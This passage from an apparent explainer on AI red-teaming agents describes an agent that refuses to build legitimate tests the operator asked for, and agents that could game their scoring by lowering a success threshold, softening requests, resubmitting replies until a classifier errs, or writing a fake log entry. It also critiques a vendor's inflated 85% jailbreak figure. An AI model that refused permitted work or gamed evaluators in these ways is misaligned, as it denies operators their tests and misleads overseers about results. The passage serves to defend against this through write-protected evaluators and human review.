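The company reports a success rate of 85%, but the same table lists only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks. Another 20 drew partial answers and 253 ended in refusals. The 85% matches the 573 attacks the software recorded as "findings", which must include at least 152 of the refusals. Exactly 152 findings have the lowest severity grade, for scores between 0.3 and 0.5, so the software apparently counted any score of at least 0.3 as a success. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so there was no independent check on either figure.

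The speed is easier to believe, since a program can run many attacks at once. The paper's claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours is harder to accept, because no team did the same test by hand. The test covered three of the 45 attacks, and Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment would take days. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

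Dheekonda also told Help Net Security that the agent in charge sometimes refused to build a legitimate test because its underlying model treated the operator's goal as harmful. This can leave a larger gap than an attacker's refusal of a single prompt, because the report may then lack a whole category, such as self-harm, instead of one attempt. He said skilled people still do better at long-range reasoning, at social engineering that depends on context and at finding new kinds of attack. He had not told Meta about the findings before publishing them.

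### Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach

An agent that edits the test can raise its score by improving the attack or by making the evaluator more lenient. A loop that keeps every change that raises the score will keep both kinds of edit. In the general loop, an attack succeeds when its score reaches a threshold $t$. If the agent could change $t$ from 1 to 0, every attempt would count as a success, and the loop would keep the edit and build on it. The agent might do this without intending to inflate the score, for example while simplifying a check that looked too strict.

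AutoRISE puts its evaluators and scoring formula in files that the agent cannot edit. AHA uses each benchmark's own evaluator and hides the answer keys, since an agent that could read them might target whatever the evaluator checks for. Dreadnode's agent has more freedom because it picks both the attacks and the scorers. Nothing in the case study suggests that it picked lenient scorers, but the gap between 59.5% and 85% shows how much the results depend on the rule for counting a success.

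Write protection solves only part of the problem, because the agent still controls the evaluator's input. AutoRISE's agent can change how its program words the requests in each harm category, so it could raise the success rate by making the requests milder. AgenticRed's systems can't alter the classifier, but they can send it one reply after another until it makes a mistake. A second evaluator not used in the search, objectives reserved for the final count, and a person reading a sample of the successes would each catch some of this.

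When the target can use tools, the evaluator also has to be out of the target's reach. Suppose the shop's evaluator looked for refunds in a log file that the agent can write to. It could then count an attack as a success when the agent had only added a line to the log and no money had left the shop. The evaluator should run outside the sandbox and read the payments database directly.
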